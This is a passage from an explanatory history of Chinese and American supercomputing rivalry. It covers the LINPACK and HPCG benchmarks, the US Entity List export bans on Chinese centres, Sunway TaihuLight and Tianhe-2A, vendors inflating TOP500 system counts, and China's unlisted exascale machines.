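Very little of Tianhe-2's speed came from its Chinese-made parts. Each of its 16,000 nodes held two Intel Xeon processors and three Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. TOP500 gives the Xeon's peak as 211 gigaflop/s, so 32,000 of them could do about 6.8 petaflop/s. The accelerators supplied about 48 of the machine's 54.9 petaflop/s peak, or 88 per cent. The Chinese front-end chips, at 144 gigaflop/s each, could together have added about 0.6 petaflop/s. China had shown that it could design and run the largest computer in the world, but it still depended on Intel, an American company, for nearly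 all of the arithmetic. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade.

When Tianhe-2 took first place, the number of Chinese systems on the list had fallen from 72 to 66 in six months, while the number of American systems had risen from 250 to 252. China's position had therefore weakened slightly by number of systems, even as it gained the fastest machine. NUDT's two Tianhe machines accounted for 16.8 per cent of the list's combined speed, which means that much of China's gain in total speed came from one military university.

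### A test that depends on memory

In the month that Tianhe-2 took first place, Dongarra and Michael Heroux of Sandia National Laboratories proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG). Dongarra had co-written LINPACK but thought it had become a poor guide to how fast machines ran real programs.

Like LINPACK, HPCG solves a system of linear equations, but the system is sparse, meaning that each equation contains only a few of the unknowns. The model problem is heat spreading through a solid block, which the program represents as a three-dimensional grid of points. Away from the edges, the equation for each point involves only that point and its 26 nearest neighbours, so each row of the matrix has 27 nonzero coefficients even if the grid has billions of points.

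Eliminating unknowns one by one, as LINPACK does, would fill many of the empty places in the matrix with new numbers. HPCG starts from a guess and improves it:

1. It multiplies the matrix by the guess and subtracts the result from the right-hand side. The difference, called the residual, shows how far each equation is from balancing.
2. It works out a rough correction. It sweeps through the grid forwards and then backwards, adjusting each unknown to fit its own equation. It does the same on three coarser grids, each with an eighth as many points as the one before, because sweeps on a fine grid are slow to remove errors that stretch across the whole block.
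3. It combines this correction with the direction of its previous move to choose a new direction.
4. It multiplies the matrix by that direction and works out how far to move. This needs a sum over every point in the grid, so all the nodes have to wait for each other.
5. It updates the guess and the residual, and goes back to the second step.

Fifty rounds make a set, and Dongarra and colleagues require an official run to repeat such sets for an hour.

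The multiplications in the first and fourth steps show why the test depends on memory. Each row needs 27 multiplications and about as many additions, or 54 operations. Its 27 coefficients take up 216 bytes, and the processor has to fetch them again on every pass because the matrix is far too big for cache. That comes to four bytes per operation, not counting the numbers that record where each coefficient belongs. If a chip's memory delivers a quarter of a byte for every operation the chip could do, the chip can run this step at no more than a sixteenth of its peak speed, about 6 per cent.

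LINPACK uses each coefficient it fetches in 64 to 512 operations, compared with two in HPCG, because it updates the matrix with a panel of 32 to 256 columns at once.

The grid is regular, so a program could get round this by storing the 27 coefficients once and reusing them for every row. Dongarra and Heroux prohibited that because the irregular grids in real simulations do not allow it. Programmers may rewrite certain parts of the code, but their version must reduce the error as much as the standard one does, even if that takes more rounds.

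### How a better score can come with a worse machine

For a laboratory that wants a high rank on a fixed budget, accelerators are a cheap way to buy peak arithmetic, and they score well on LINPACK because the benchmark keeps its data close to the arithmetic circuits. Spending the same money on faster memory or a faster network would do little for the laboratory's rank, although many of its simulations would run faster. Dongarra and Heroux expected the gap between LINPACK scores and application performance to widen, and warned that the fastest route to an exaflop on LINPACK might be "very unattractive for our real applications".

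Their example was the American supercomputer Titan. In its LINPACK run, the GPUs did all the floating-point work, and the ordinary AMD processors only supported them. Scientists who moved a real program to Titan usually ran it entirely on the AMD processors first, then shifted suitable pieces to the GPUs. In Titan's early years, most users therefore got far less speed from it than the list reported.

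Dongarra and Heroux themselves made part of the counterargument. Researchers were rewriting programs so that more of the work followed the dense pattern that accelerators handle well, and the more they succeeded, the better a machine like Titan would serve them. Dongarra and Heroux also wanted to keep LINPACK for its long record of results and its value as a stress test. In later slides, Dongarra added that a computer that does badly on LINPACK will probably disappoint its users on everything else. He also complained that buyers choose machines on one number and that runs lasting days waste a valuable resource.

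### HPCG scores in 2014

HPCG results from June 2014 put the largest machines of several countries side by side:

| Machine | Country | LINPACK (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | China | 33.86 | 0.580 | 1.7% |
| K computer | Japan | 10.51 | 0.427 | 4.1% |
| Titan | United States | 17.59 | 0.322 | 1.8% |
| Mira | United States | 8.59 | 0.101 | 1.2% |
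| Piz Daint | Switzerland | 6.27 | 0.099 | 1.6% |

Tianhe-2 reached about 1 per cent of its peak on HPCG, but the American machines did no better. Mira, at Argonne National Laboratory, had the lowest share of the five, although it had no accelerators. Tianhe-2 was 1.9 times as fast as Titan on LINPACK and 1.8 times as fast on HPCG, so the new test left China's lead almost unchanged. LINPACK had underrated Japan's K computer, which also had no accelerators. K ran at less than a third of Tianhe-2's speed on LINPACK but at nearly three quarters of it on HPCG, where it overtook Titan.

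These were early scores, and programmers were still learning to tune the test, so small differences between machines may not mean much.

### Why governments respond to rankings

LINPACK remained politically influential even though the president's advisers, a senior official at Livermore and the test's own co-author had all explained its limits. The political scientists Kelley and Simmons argue in *Politics by Number* that numerical ratings put pressure on governments because they reduce a complicated subject to something anyone can compare in seconds. Once such comparisons enter public debate, they are hard to dislodge.

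Kelley and Simmons describe several ways the pressure works. Voters and interest groups can use a poor rating to demand action. The rating may also embarrass the responsible minister or agency in front of foreign colleagues, leading them to act before the next edition. Investors and other outsiders may change their behaviour too. Kelley and Simmons expect the effect to be strongest when a respected body publishes comparable ratings regularly and the press covers them widely.

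Kelley and Simmons tested the theory on human trafficking rather than supercomputers, using 2000–2011 data on the US State Department's annual ratings of how well countries fight it. In any given year, countries that the department included in its report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely as other countries to make trafficking a crime. They checked whether the department had picked countries that were about to change their laws anyway and found no sign of it, but they accept that statistics of this kind cannot prove cause.

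The TOP500 meets most of their conditions, since it is numerical, regular, respected and widely reported. But it differs in ways that could matter a great deal. The State Department rates governments to change their conduct, and since 2004 the law has tied its ratings to American aid. The TOP500's editors rank machines that owners choose to enter, and penalise nobody. Passing a law is also much cheaper than building a supercomputer. The trafficking study makes it plausible that the list influences governments, but does not show how much.

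Direct evidence about the TOP500 is mostly anecdotal. The Register reported that when South Korea slipped in the June 2013 list, the director of its national supercomputing centre received phone calls from displeased people in power. In his speeches, Obama used China's first place to argue for research money, most of it for other fields. The speeches are not evidence that Tianhe-1A led the United States to buy faster machines, and the laboratories' plans for Titan and Sequoia probably predated it.

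## 2015–2016: The first export ban and the machine that followed it

Intel chips did nearly all of Tianhe-2's arithmetic. In July 2014 Chinese reviewers approved an upgrade to newer Intel chips, but the US government blocked the sale. In February 2015 it put the machine's designer and three Chinese supercomputer centres on the Entity List, which barred them from buying American technology without a licence. Sixteen months later a different Chinese machine, built with Chinese processors, took first place on the TOP500. Several observers credited the ban with pushing China into making its own chips, but China had started developing them years earlier.

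### How the Entity List works

The Entity List restricts exports according to the buyer, unlike the speed limits that Washington had used since 1991, which applied to machines. Anyone who wants to send goods covered by US export rules to an organisation on this published list must first get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The government created the list to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Officials later widened the grounds to cover other activities against US security or foreign policy, according to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015).

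A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which organisations go on the list. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. To add one, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It gives no warning, because a buyer that knew it was about to be listed could stock up or start trading under another name.

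For each organisation, the committee decides which goods need a licence and how officials will treat applications. The February 2015 rule covered eleven names. Seven were people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that the committee accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group, and officials were to presume that any application to sell to them should be denied. The other four were Chinese organisations. Selling them any item covered by US export rules required a licence, but officials were to consider applications case by case, so some sales could in principle still go ahead.

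The Entity List restricted purchases that the speed formula had allowed. Organisations on the list needed a licence for even a single chip. Under the 2006 formula, one of Tianhe-2's Xeon processors scored about 0.06 weighted teraflops, less than a tenth of that year's limit for China, so a Chinese buyer could order thousands of them and connect them with its own network.

### The notice, the refusal and the rule

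In August 2014, before it used the Entity List, the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to ship Xeon processors and Xeon Phi accelerators for certain supercomputer projects of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Intel confirmed to The Register that it had applied and the department had refused (*US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins*). Intel did not name the projects, but the Tianhe-2 upgrade was probably among them, since Chinese reviewers had approved it a month before the notice.

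The listing took effect on 18 February 2015. It named NUDT, which designed both Tianhe machines, and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects* pointed out that Inspur was not listed. The press noticed only in April, when Intel confirmed the refusal. *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers* (Burt, 2015) reported that the order also applied to Nvidia, whose GPUs Tianhe-1A used. In the same week, the Department of Energy announced a $200 million contract with Intel and Cray for a large supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory.

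### The stated ground

The committee said NUDT had used American processors, boards and coprocessors to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". In US export rules, that phrase covers research on nuclear weapons and their design as well as explosions, so Burt's reference to a fear about "nuclear tests" was too narrow.

The committee published no evidence for its belief. It was plausible, since the Department of Energy had concluded in the 1990s that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme, but that conclusion does not show how China used these machines. Outsiders cannot tell from the rule whether officials had specific intelligence about programs run in Guangzhou or Tianjin, or inferred nuclear use from NUDT's military role.

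The rule does not include either machine's speed or TOP500 rank. The choice of targets also suggests that officials did not select them by rank. Tianhe-1A had fallen to 17th place by then. The committee left out the centre in Shenzhen, whose Nebulae had come third in 2010, and the one in Jinan, which had a machine with Chinese processors; Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) added both six years later. NUDT and its two machines linked the four listed organisations. Tianhe-2's fame may have drawn officials' attention, but nothing in the rule supports that.

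### The Tianhe-2 upgrade

TechCentral.ie's *100-petaflop supercomputer being built by China* (2012) reported that China aimed to reach 100 petaflop/s in 2015 and one exaflop/s in 2018. When Tianhe-2 took first place the following year, HPCwire (2013) reported that the plan to bring the machine to 100 petaflop/s still stood. TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China* (2015) described the intended upgrade as a doubling to 110 petaflop/s with more of the same Intel parts. But according to Qian (2016), in *China's HPC development in the next 5 years*, the plan was to replace the accelerators with Knights Landing, Intel's next generation. Depei Qian is a computer scientist in China's state supercomputing programme, so his account is probably more reliable.

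Both accounts put the new machine at roughly twice Tianhe-2's peak of 54.9 petaflop/s. But Burt compared the new machine's 110 petaflop/s with a "peak" of 33.68, which is close to Tianhe-2's LINPACK speed, so his readers would have expected it to be about three times as fast.

After the ban, NUDT had to use an accelerator of its own, the Matrix-2000. By December 2016 engineers had upgraded the network and added nodes, but the new accelerators were still in development. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator* (2017) reported that the work was about a quarter complete in September 2017 and due to finish that November. The peak of the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, breaks down like this:

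- Each Matrix-2000 has 128 cores, which each do 16 FP64 operations per cycle at 1.2 billion cycles a second. 128 × 16 × 1.2 billion is about 2.46 teraflop/s.
- Each of the 17,792 nodes holds two of them, so the machine has 35,584, with a combined peak of 87.5 petaflop/s.
- The nodes also hold 35,584 Intel Xeons at 0.211 teraflop/s each, which adds 7.5 petaflop/s.
- The total is 95 petaflop/s.

Chinese chips therefore supplied about 92 per cent of the upgraded machine's peak performance, whereas Intel chips had supplied practically all of the original's. NUDT said that a factory in China had made the Matrix-2000 but would not disclose the manufacturing process.

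The ban probably delayed the project by about two years. The Register had predicted that it would slow China only slightly, and called anyone expecting more "either very foolish or dangerously misinformed". The delay was longer than The Register predicted, but it did not improve American rankings. Tianhe-2 stayed in first place at its old speed until June 2016, when another Chinese machine replaced it.

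Dongarra credited NUDT with designing and installing a replacement for Intel's accelerator in about two years, which he called impressive because the new chip roughly matched Knights Landing. Some of the work must have begun before the ban. NUDT showed the chip at a conference in Germany in mid-2015, a few months after the listing, and already gave its speed as 2.4 teraflop/s. The Next Platform reported from the conference that the university had worked for years on digital signal processors, the family of chips the Matrix-2000 came from, and inferred that NUDT had already tested the design. The ban seems to have turned a side project into the main accelerator of China's best-known supercomputer.

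### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, at the national supercomputing centre in Wuxi, near Shanghai, reached 93 petaflop/s on LINPACK, against a theoretical peak of 125.4. It was 2.75 times as fast as Tianhe-2 and 5.3 times as fast as Titan, the fastest American machine. Each of its 40,960 nodes held a single Chinese processor, the ShenWei SW26010, with 4 large cores to manage the work and 256 small ones to do most of the arithmetic. TOP500 described the processors as designed and built entirely in China.

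The machine also drew less power than Tianhe-2, 15.4 megawatts against 17.8, and did three times as much LINPACK arithmetic per watt. Dongarra told the blog of the American supercomputing conference SC16 (2016) that China was "leapfrogging the U.S. by a considerable amount". He linked this to the export ban, saying China had since invested heavily in research and begun replacing Intel's chips with its own designs.

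### Did the ban make China self-reliant?

The ShenWei chips are much older than the ban. In an August 2010 talk on the 863 programme, the state research fund that paid for much of China's supercomputing, Qian described plans for three petaflop machines, two of which were to include some Chinese processors (Qian 2010, *HPC-related R&D in 863 Program*). One of the three, at Jinan, became Sunway BlueLight, which ran entirely on 16-core ShenWei SW1600 chips. It reached 0.796 petaflop/s and came 14th on the November 2011 list, according to TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan*.

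The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology built both BlueLight and TaihuLight. *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) states that the TaihuLight processor was based on the SW1600. The newer processor was about 22 times as fast, at 3.06 teraflop/s against 0.14.

The timing also makes it very unlikely that the ban started the project. TaihuLight's builders delivered it in April 2016, fourteen months after the listing and twenty after the notice to Intel. NUDT had a working design for its accelerator by mid-2015 but took until late 2017 to install it. Another team could hardly have designed a 260-core processor, manufactured more than 40,000 copies and written the software in less time. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, judged that the embargo "probably didn't impact" TaihuLight's schedule, because the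 machine was already due to use ShenWei chips.

The ban did change what happened at NUDT, as well as official policy. In a 2016 talk, Qian listed "self-controllable technologies" among the motives for China's next supercomputing project and called them a lesson from the embargo. The project began in February 2016 and aimed to build an exascale machine from Chinese processors. Scientific Computing World reported in 2015 that the embargo was also encouraging Chinese work on coprocessors. The ban therefore gave Chinese planners a strong reason to rely on domestic chips sooner and in more machines, but the chips in the machine that made the headlines would have existed without it.

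It is harder to say how independent those chips were. insideHPC's *Chinese Sunway Bluelight Super is DEC Alpha, One Decade Removed* (2011) reported that each core of the SW1600 closely resembled an improved version of the Alpha, a 1990s processor from the American company Digital Equipment Corporation. Five years later Feldman still treated the Alpha connection as speculation, and American officials accepted that the newer chip's instruction set was a Chinese development. Qian himself said in December 2016 that China was still weak in processors, accelerators and new kinds of memory, and that its scientists relied on imported commercial software.

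### Fast arithmetic, slow memory

TaihuLight did much worse on HPCG, which depends on memory speed. Dongarra, Heroux and Luszczek (2016), in *HPCG Update*, gave the scores for June 2016:

| Machine | Country | LINPACK (petaflop/s) | HPCG (petaflop/s) | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-2 | China | 33.86 | 0.580 | 1.1% |
| K computer | Japan | 10.51 | 0.554 | 4.9% |
| Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.01 | 0.371 | 0.3% |
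| Sequoia | United States | 17.17 | 0.330 | 1.6% |
| Titan | United States | 17.59 | 0.322 | 1.2% |

TaihuLight was 5.3 times as fast as Titan on LINPACK but only 1.15 times as fast on HPCG. On HPCG it was also slower than Tianhe-2, the older Chinese machine it had replaced at the top of the list. In 2014, Tianhe-2's lead over Titan had been almost the same on both tests, so this was the first time the choice of test made a large difference to a comparison between the leading Chinese and American machines. By November, TaihuLight ranked fourth on HPCG, behind a new Japanese machine (HPCG, 2016).

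The processor's cores could do 3.06 trillion operations a second, but its memory delivered only 136.5 billion bytes a second, or one byte for every 22 operations. HPCG's main step needs about four bytes for every operation, so memory alone limited the chip to about 34 billion operations a second on that step, or 1.1 per cent of peak. Network and other delays lowered the result further. TaihuLight also had a small memory capacity of 1.31 petabytes, slightly less than the K computer, which had about a ninth of its LINPACK speed.

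Some of this was a deliberate tradeoff. Memory uses a lot of electricity, and Feldman noted that TaihuLight's excellent power efficiency would have suffered with a more reasonable amount. Instead of an ordinary data cache, each small core had 64 kilobytes of fast memory that the programmer had to fill and empty by hand. But the 64 small cores in each group could pass numbers to one another without going through main memory, which helped programs that work on regular grids.

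Three of the six finalists for the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize had run on TaihuLight. A simulation of how crystals coarsen ran at 39.7 petaflop/s, or 32 per cent of peak, and one of surface waves ran at 30.7. An atmospheric model detailed enough to show clouds ran at 1.5, or 1.2 per cent of peak. The two faster programs calculate each point's next state directly from its neighbours, while the atmospheric model solves a large system of equations at every step, much as HPCG does. This lowers its operations per second but lets it take longer time steps, so its slower rate does not mean it was the least useful of the three.

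Heroux, HPCG's co-author, told The Next Platform that it would be dangerous to treat either LINPACK or HPCG alone as the more important measure, since some machines are designed to do a few things very well. TaihuLight seems to have been such a machine. It was one of the best in the world for a climate scientist whose program had been rewritten for it, but an ordinary climate program might have run better on Tianhe-2.

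### The National Strategic Computing Initiative

The United States had set out its own plan a year before TaihuLight appeared. In July 2015 President Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative, which was to coordinate federal agencies' work on supercomputing. It drew partly on an assessment of foreign supercomputing that US officials had made in 2012, which had warned that Chinese investment was accelerating. The initiative had five objectives:

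1. Build a capable exascale system sooner, with about 100 times the performance of 10-petaflop machines on a range of government applications.
2. Bring the technology for simulation closer to the technology for analysing large amounts of data.
3. Find a way forward over the next 15 years for computing after the limits of current chip technology.
4. Strengthen everything that supports supercomputing in the country, including networks, algorithms, software and training.
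5. Make lasting arrangements for government, industry and universities to share the benefits.

The first objective defined success by applications rather than by LINPACK, as the president's science council had advised in 2010. China's exascale target, as Qian described it in 2016, was a peak of one exaflop/s with a LINPACK efficiency above 60 per cent, so a machine with a LINPACK speed of just over 0.6 exaflop/s could have met it. Dongarra gave the target dates as 2020 for China and 2023 for the United States, but part of China's three-year lead may have come from its easier definition.

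In April 2016, Ezell and Atkinson (2016) urged Congress to fund the initiative and to reform export controls to match the computers then in use. Their think-tank study, *The Vital Importance of High-Performance Computing to U.S. Competitiveness*, forecast two Chinese machines of 100 petaflop/s before the end of the year. TaihuLight therefore did not surprise specialists, though Dongarra said it was larger and faster than rumoured.

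### The NSA–DOE meeting

On 28 and 29 September 2016, about 60 people met at a research park of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, to assess the significance of TaihuLight. The hosts were the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, and the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Forty participants came from government, ten from industry and ten from universities and other organisations. Their conclusions appeared that December in NSA-DOE's *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016).

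The participants judged that China had reached "near-peer status" with the United States. They considered TaihuLight innovative and largely home-grown, and wrote, "It is not a stunt." In their view, earlier Chinese machines had been impressive only on benchmarks, but scientists were using this one for advanced research. Their main evidence was the three Gordon Bell finalists, and they noted that no Chinese team had been a finalist before. This was better evidence than the LINPACK score because it came from real programs, though Chinese teams had tuned them for the machine.

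They also wrote that TaihuLight's 93 petaflop/s was significantly more than all the computing speed then available to DOE, and named Titan, Sequoia, Mira and Trinity. This is right on LINPACK, where the four machines total about 51 petaflop/s. The same four total 1.0 petaflop/s on HPCG, 2.7 times TaihuLight's score. An appendix mentions TaihuLight's weak HPCG result but does not make this comparison.

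The participants thought the United States was extremely likely to lose its leadership if nothing changed, and many suggested that China could be ahead as early as 2020. They based this forecast on China's rate of investment, its exascale plans and its growing control over its own chips and software. They were not predicting the next TOP500 list, since IBM and Nvidia were already building two American machines of about 150 petaflop/s, due in 2017 and 2018, that would probably beat TaihuLight. The forecast is hard to check because the participants defined leadership broadly, in terms of people, applications, systems and technology, and set no threshold for any of them.

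Most of those present also had something to gain from alarm. They ran supercomputers, built them or depended on them for research, and their main recommendation was a surge of federal spending for about ten years. That does not make them wrong, and few people outside the field could have judged TaihuLight's design. But they said they could not put probabilities on the harms they described, which ranged from delayed weapons to lost industries. One comparison was with shipbuilding, where commercial yards had moved abroad and the US Navy now had to support its own suppliers at great cost.

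The participants disagreed less about China's abilities than about its motives. Those from industry, who knew Chinese researchers and centres, said Americans could easily misread China's investment. In their experience, the Chinese saw computing mainly as a way to lift people out of poverty and help companies make better products. But China was using its machines to design nuclear reactors and jet engines, and the participants thought such programs were good proxies for the tools needed to design weapons.

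The meeting came close to criticising the previous year's export controls. The participants concluded that controls on supercomputer components hurt American companies and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". They asked the initiative's leaders to update the rules to fit what China could now do. Much of their evidence was anecdotal, and some of it concerned decisions from the 1980s. Tianhe-2's late upgrade is evidence that a ban could slow a particular machine, at least for a while, but a ban on American chips could do little to stop TaihuLight, which used none.

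Finally, they warned that if China fielded a weapon designed on superior computers and American analysts could not estimate what it could do, there was a serious possibility of "over- or under-estimating the threat". Either error could distort research spending and defence planning and lead to wrong responses in a crisis. TaihuLight's LINPACK speed would have put China's weapons designers far ahead of any American laboratory, while its HPCG result would have put them about level with Oak Ridge. Which measure was nearer the truth depended on the programs those designers ran, which China did not publish.

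## 2017–2023: System counts, wider bans and China's withdrawal from the list

In June 2016, when TaihuLight took first place, China also had more systems on the list than the United States for the first time, 167 to 165. The two countries tied at 171 that November, and the United States moved back ahead in June 2017, 169 to 160. In November 2017 China led 202 to 143. Bio-IT World's *America Just Can't Match China's Exploding Supercomputing Power* (2017) based its headline on that count and on China's hold on the top two places.

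The system count was easy to inflate, but it soon began to understate China's computing power. From 2019 the US government added twelve more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List, and Chinese laboratories stopped submitting their fastest machines.

### How vendors raised the count

China's count had long been unstable. TOP500 recorded 76 Chinese systems in June 2014, 61 that November, 37 in June 2015 and 109 in November 2015. Sugon, a server maker also known as Dawning, accounted for more than 60 per cent of that last increase, going from five systems to about 50. "The large number of submissions came from Sugon," Dongarra told China Daily (*Tianhe-2 retains world's most powerful supercomputer*, 2015).

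The Next Platform found that most of Sugon's new entries were near the bottom of the list, had very similar designs and belonged to telecoms and internet companies. It concluded that Sugon had persuaded its customers to run LINPACK, partly to win recognition in a home market that American firms had dominated. Much of the apparent tripling of China's supercomputing in six months came from a change in who ran the test.

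TOP500 counts each submitted cluster as a separate system, even when one company owns several. Suppose a company has 15,000 ordinary servers that each manage about one teraflop/s on LINPACK. They would have ranked seventh in November 2017 if submitted as a single machine of 15 petaflop/s. If the company had instead split them into groups just fast enough to pass that list's entry level of 0.548 petaflop/s, they would have counted as 27 systems with the same total speed.

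Critics complained that vendors were submitting many systems to the TOP500 that were not built for scientific computing. In The Next Platform's *The TOP500 is Dead, Long Live The TOP500*, Gilad Shainer pointed to 19 systems on the November 2017 list that one manufacturer had installed at one Chinese cloud company. He judged that more than 45 per cent of the list was not scientific supercomputing. Shainer had a commercial interest in the complaint, as a marketing executive at Mellanox, which sold fast networks to supercomputer centres, but independent reviewers at ServeTheHome found the same pattern. *Top500 June 2019 Our New Systems Analysis* (2019) counted 94 new systems, 47 of them from the Chinese company Lenovo. Of those 47, 31 used the same Intel processor from 2016 and the same ordinary Ethernet network. ServeTheHome called this "list stuffing" and thought the machines were probably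 built for web hosting.

Lenovo had announced that it wanted to be the world's largest provider of TOP500 systems by 2020, and it reached that goal in 2018, according to DataCenterNews Asia Pacific. Some of its customers were outside China. In November 2019 Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur, another Chinese maker, had 310 systems on the list between them, while China had 227, so at least 83 of the 310 were in other countries.

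American companies had done much the same thing earlier. The November 2008 list has at least four identical Hewlett-Packard clusters in a row, each at 26.29 teraflop/s and listed under "Semiconductor Company (Q)", United States. When China first took the lead in 2016, Feldman (2016) wrote in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy* that anonymous commercial clusters had probably inflated China's total "to some degree", and that the United States and others had such entries too.

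The largest American owners of computers mostly stayed off the list. The Next Platform estimated in 2017 that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook had enough servers to make more than 500 clusters of 15 petaflop/s each, which would have pushed everything below sixth place off the list. It called the idea that the United States had less computing power than China "utterly ridiculous". The estimate depends on rough guesses about private companies' servers, but even if it was several times too high, those four firms could have changed which country had the most systems on the list at any time.

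### The count against total speed

Adding up speed instead of counting machines gives a different picture from the same lists:

| List | Systems, China | Systems, US | Share of total speed, China | Share of total speed, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2016 | 171 | 171 | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| Nov 2017 | 202 | 143 | 35.4% | 29.6% |
| June 2018 | 206 | 124 | 29.1% | 38.2% |
| Nov 2018 | 227 | 109 | 31% | 38% |
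| June 2019 | 219 | 116 | 29.9% | 38.4% |
| Nov 2019 | 227 | 118 | 31.9% | 37.8% |

In November 2017 China led the Top500 list in both number of systems and combined speed. But EPCC's *Top500* (2017), an analysis from the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reported that China's share of the systems had grown by about seven percentage points in six months while its share of the speed had grown by less than two. The new machines were small. TaihuLight and Tianhe-2 supplied 127 of China's roughly 299 petaflop/s. The other 200 Chinese systems averaged 0.86 petaflop/s each, compared with 1.75 for the average American system.

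The count was also a weak sign of technical independence. Intel processors ran all but 29 of the 500 machines, so at least 173 of China's 202 depended on an American chip. TaihuLight used none, unlike most of the machines that gave China its lead in numbers.

A year later, in November 2018, China had more than twice as many systems as the United States, but their combined speed was about four fifths of the US total. Total speed is harder to inflate with small clusters, though two or three very large machines can change it substantially.

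### Summit takes first place

In June 2018, two large machines that together supplied about 16 per cent of the TOP500 list's combined speed helped raise the American share from 29.6 to 38.2 per cent, even though the number of American systems fell (TOP500, 2018). Summit, which IBM built for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 122.3 petaflop/s on LINPACK and ended five years of Chinese first places. Its sister machine Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore, came third with 71.6 petaflop/s. The upgraded Tianhe-2A, with its Chinese accelerators, came fourth with 61.4 petaflop/s.

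Summit, which replaced TaihuLight at the top of the list, was 1.3 times as fast on LINPACK but six times as fast on HPCG, at 2.93 petaflop/s against 0.48. Its lead was therefore much larger than the LINPACK results indicated for simulations that spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

The system count still shaped the coverage. Defense One's *US Retakes Supercomputing Crown, But China Has Far More of Them* (2018) described China as leaving the United States "in the dust" in its share of the world's top supercomputers. The same list could be used to argue that either country was ahead.

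### The bans of 2019 and 2021

On 24 June 2019, a week after a new TOP500 list came out, the Commerce Department added five Chinese organisations to the Entity List. They were Sugon, three related companies that designed or made processors, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. By default, officials were to deny any application to sell to them.

The stated reasons went beyond those of 2015, when officials had cited nuclear weapons work and given no speeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT, the military university that designed the Tianhe machines, as the "three entities leading China's development of exascale high performance computing". It also gives military grounds, including that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and that a research institute of the Chinese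 army's General Staff owned the Wuxi institute. NUDT had been buying goods under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. Exascale work alone might not have been enough for a listing, but US officials now cited a computing-speed milestone among their reasons.

The listing hit one of China's three routes to exascale much harder than the others. NUDT and the Sunway team used Chinese designs. Sugon's prototype used a processor from its affiliate Hygon, which was among the listed companies and had licensed the design from the American firm AMD. TOP500's earlier article *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* had predicted that Washington would "effectively scuttle" China's plans for supercomputers of this type if it cut off such licences.

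The second round came on 8 April 2021 and covered seven organisations. They were the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, namely Phytium in Tianjin, Sunway Microelectronics in Chengdu, and the Shanghai design centre behind the ShenWei name. Licence applications again faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) states that the seven had bought American goods for activities that supported China's military, its military modernisation "and/or" its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The rule does not specify which of these activities each organisation supported, and it does not mention exascale.

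### Exascale machines that were not on the list

By then China probably had two exascale machines. The Next Platform reported in October 2021 that both had passed one exaflop/s on LINPACK that March, a month before the second round of listings. A contact at a Chinese centre had first told the publication about the results in April, off the record, and was unhappy that so much engineering would get no international recognition.

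In November, at the main American supercomputing conference, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave more precise figures. He said that the new Sunway machine, OceanLight, had a peak of about 1.3 exaflop/s and had sustained 1.05. Tianhe-3, the successor to NUDT's earlier machines, had a peak of 1.7 and had reached 1.3 on LINPACK. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* reported that several sources had corroborated the main details, and that a third machine, Sugon's, which depended on American technology, might be late.

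The best public evidence came from scientific papers, some of them written for the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021) described simulating a quantum computer on "a new Sunway supercomputer". Google's Sycamore quantum processor had finished a task in 200 seconds that Google's researchers had estimated would take Summit 10,000 years. According to *Redefining the Quantum Supremacy Baseline With a New Generation Sunway Supercomputer* (2021), the Sunway machine could do it within a week.

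These papers show that a very large machine existed and that scientists were using it, but they are much weaker evidence of its speed. Ten thousand years is about 520,000 times as long as a week, and no estimate put OceanLight at more than about ten times Summit's speed. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from a better algorithm or from an original estimate that was too high.

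OceanLight's processor is better documented. *New Sunway*, a compilation of published specifications, lists 390 cores, about 14 teraflop/s in FP64 and memory that delivers 307 billion bytes a second. A peak of 1.3 exaflop/s would take about 93,000 of these processors, more than twice as many as TaihuLight has. Each is 4.6 times as fast at arithmetic as TaihuLight's processor but has only 2.25 times the memory bandwidth, so its memory can deliver one byte for every 46 operations, compared with one for every 22 on TaihuLight.

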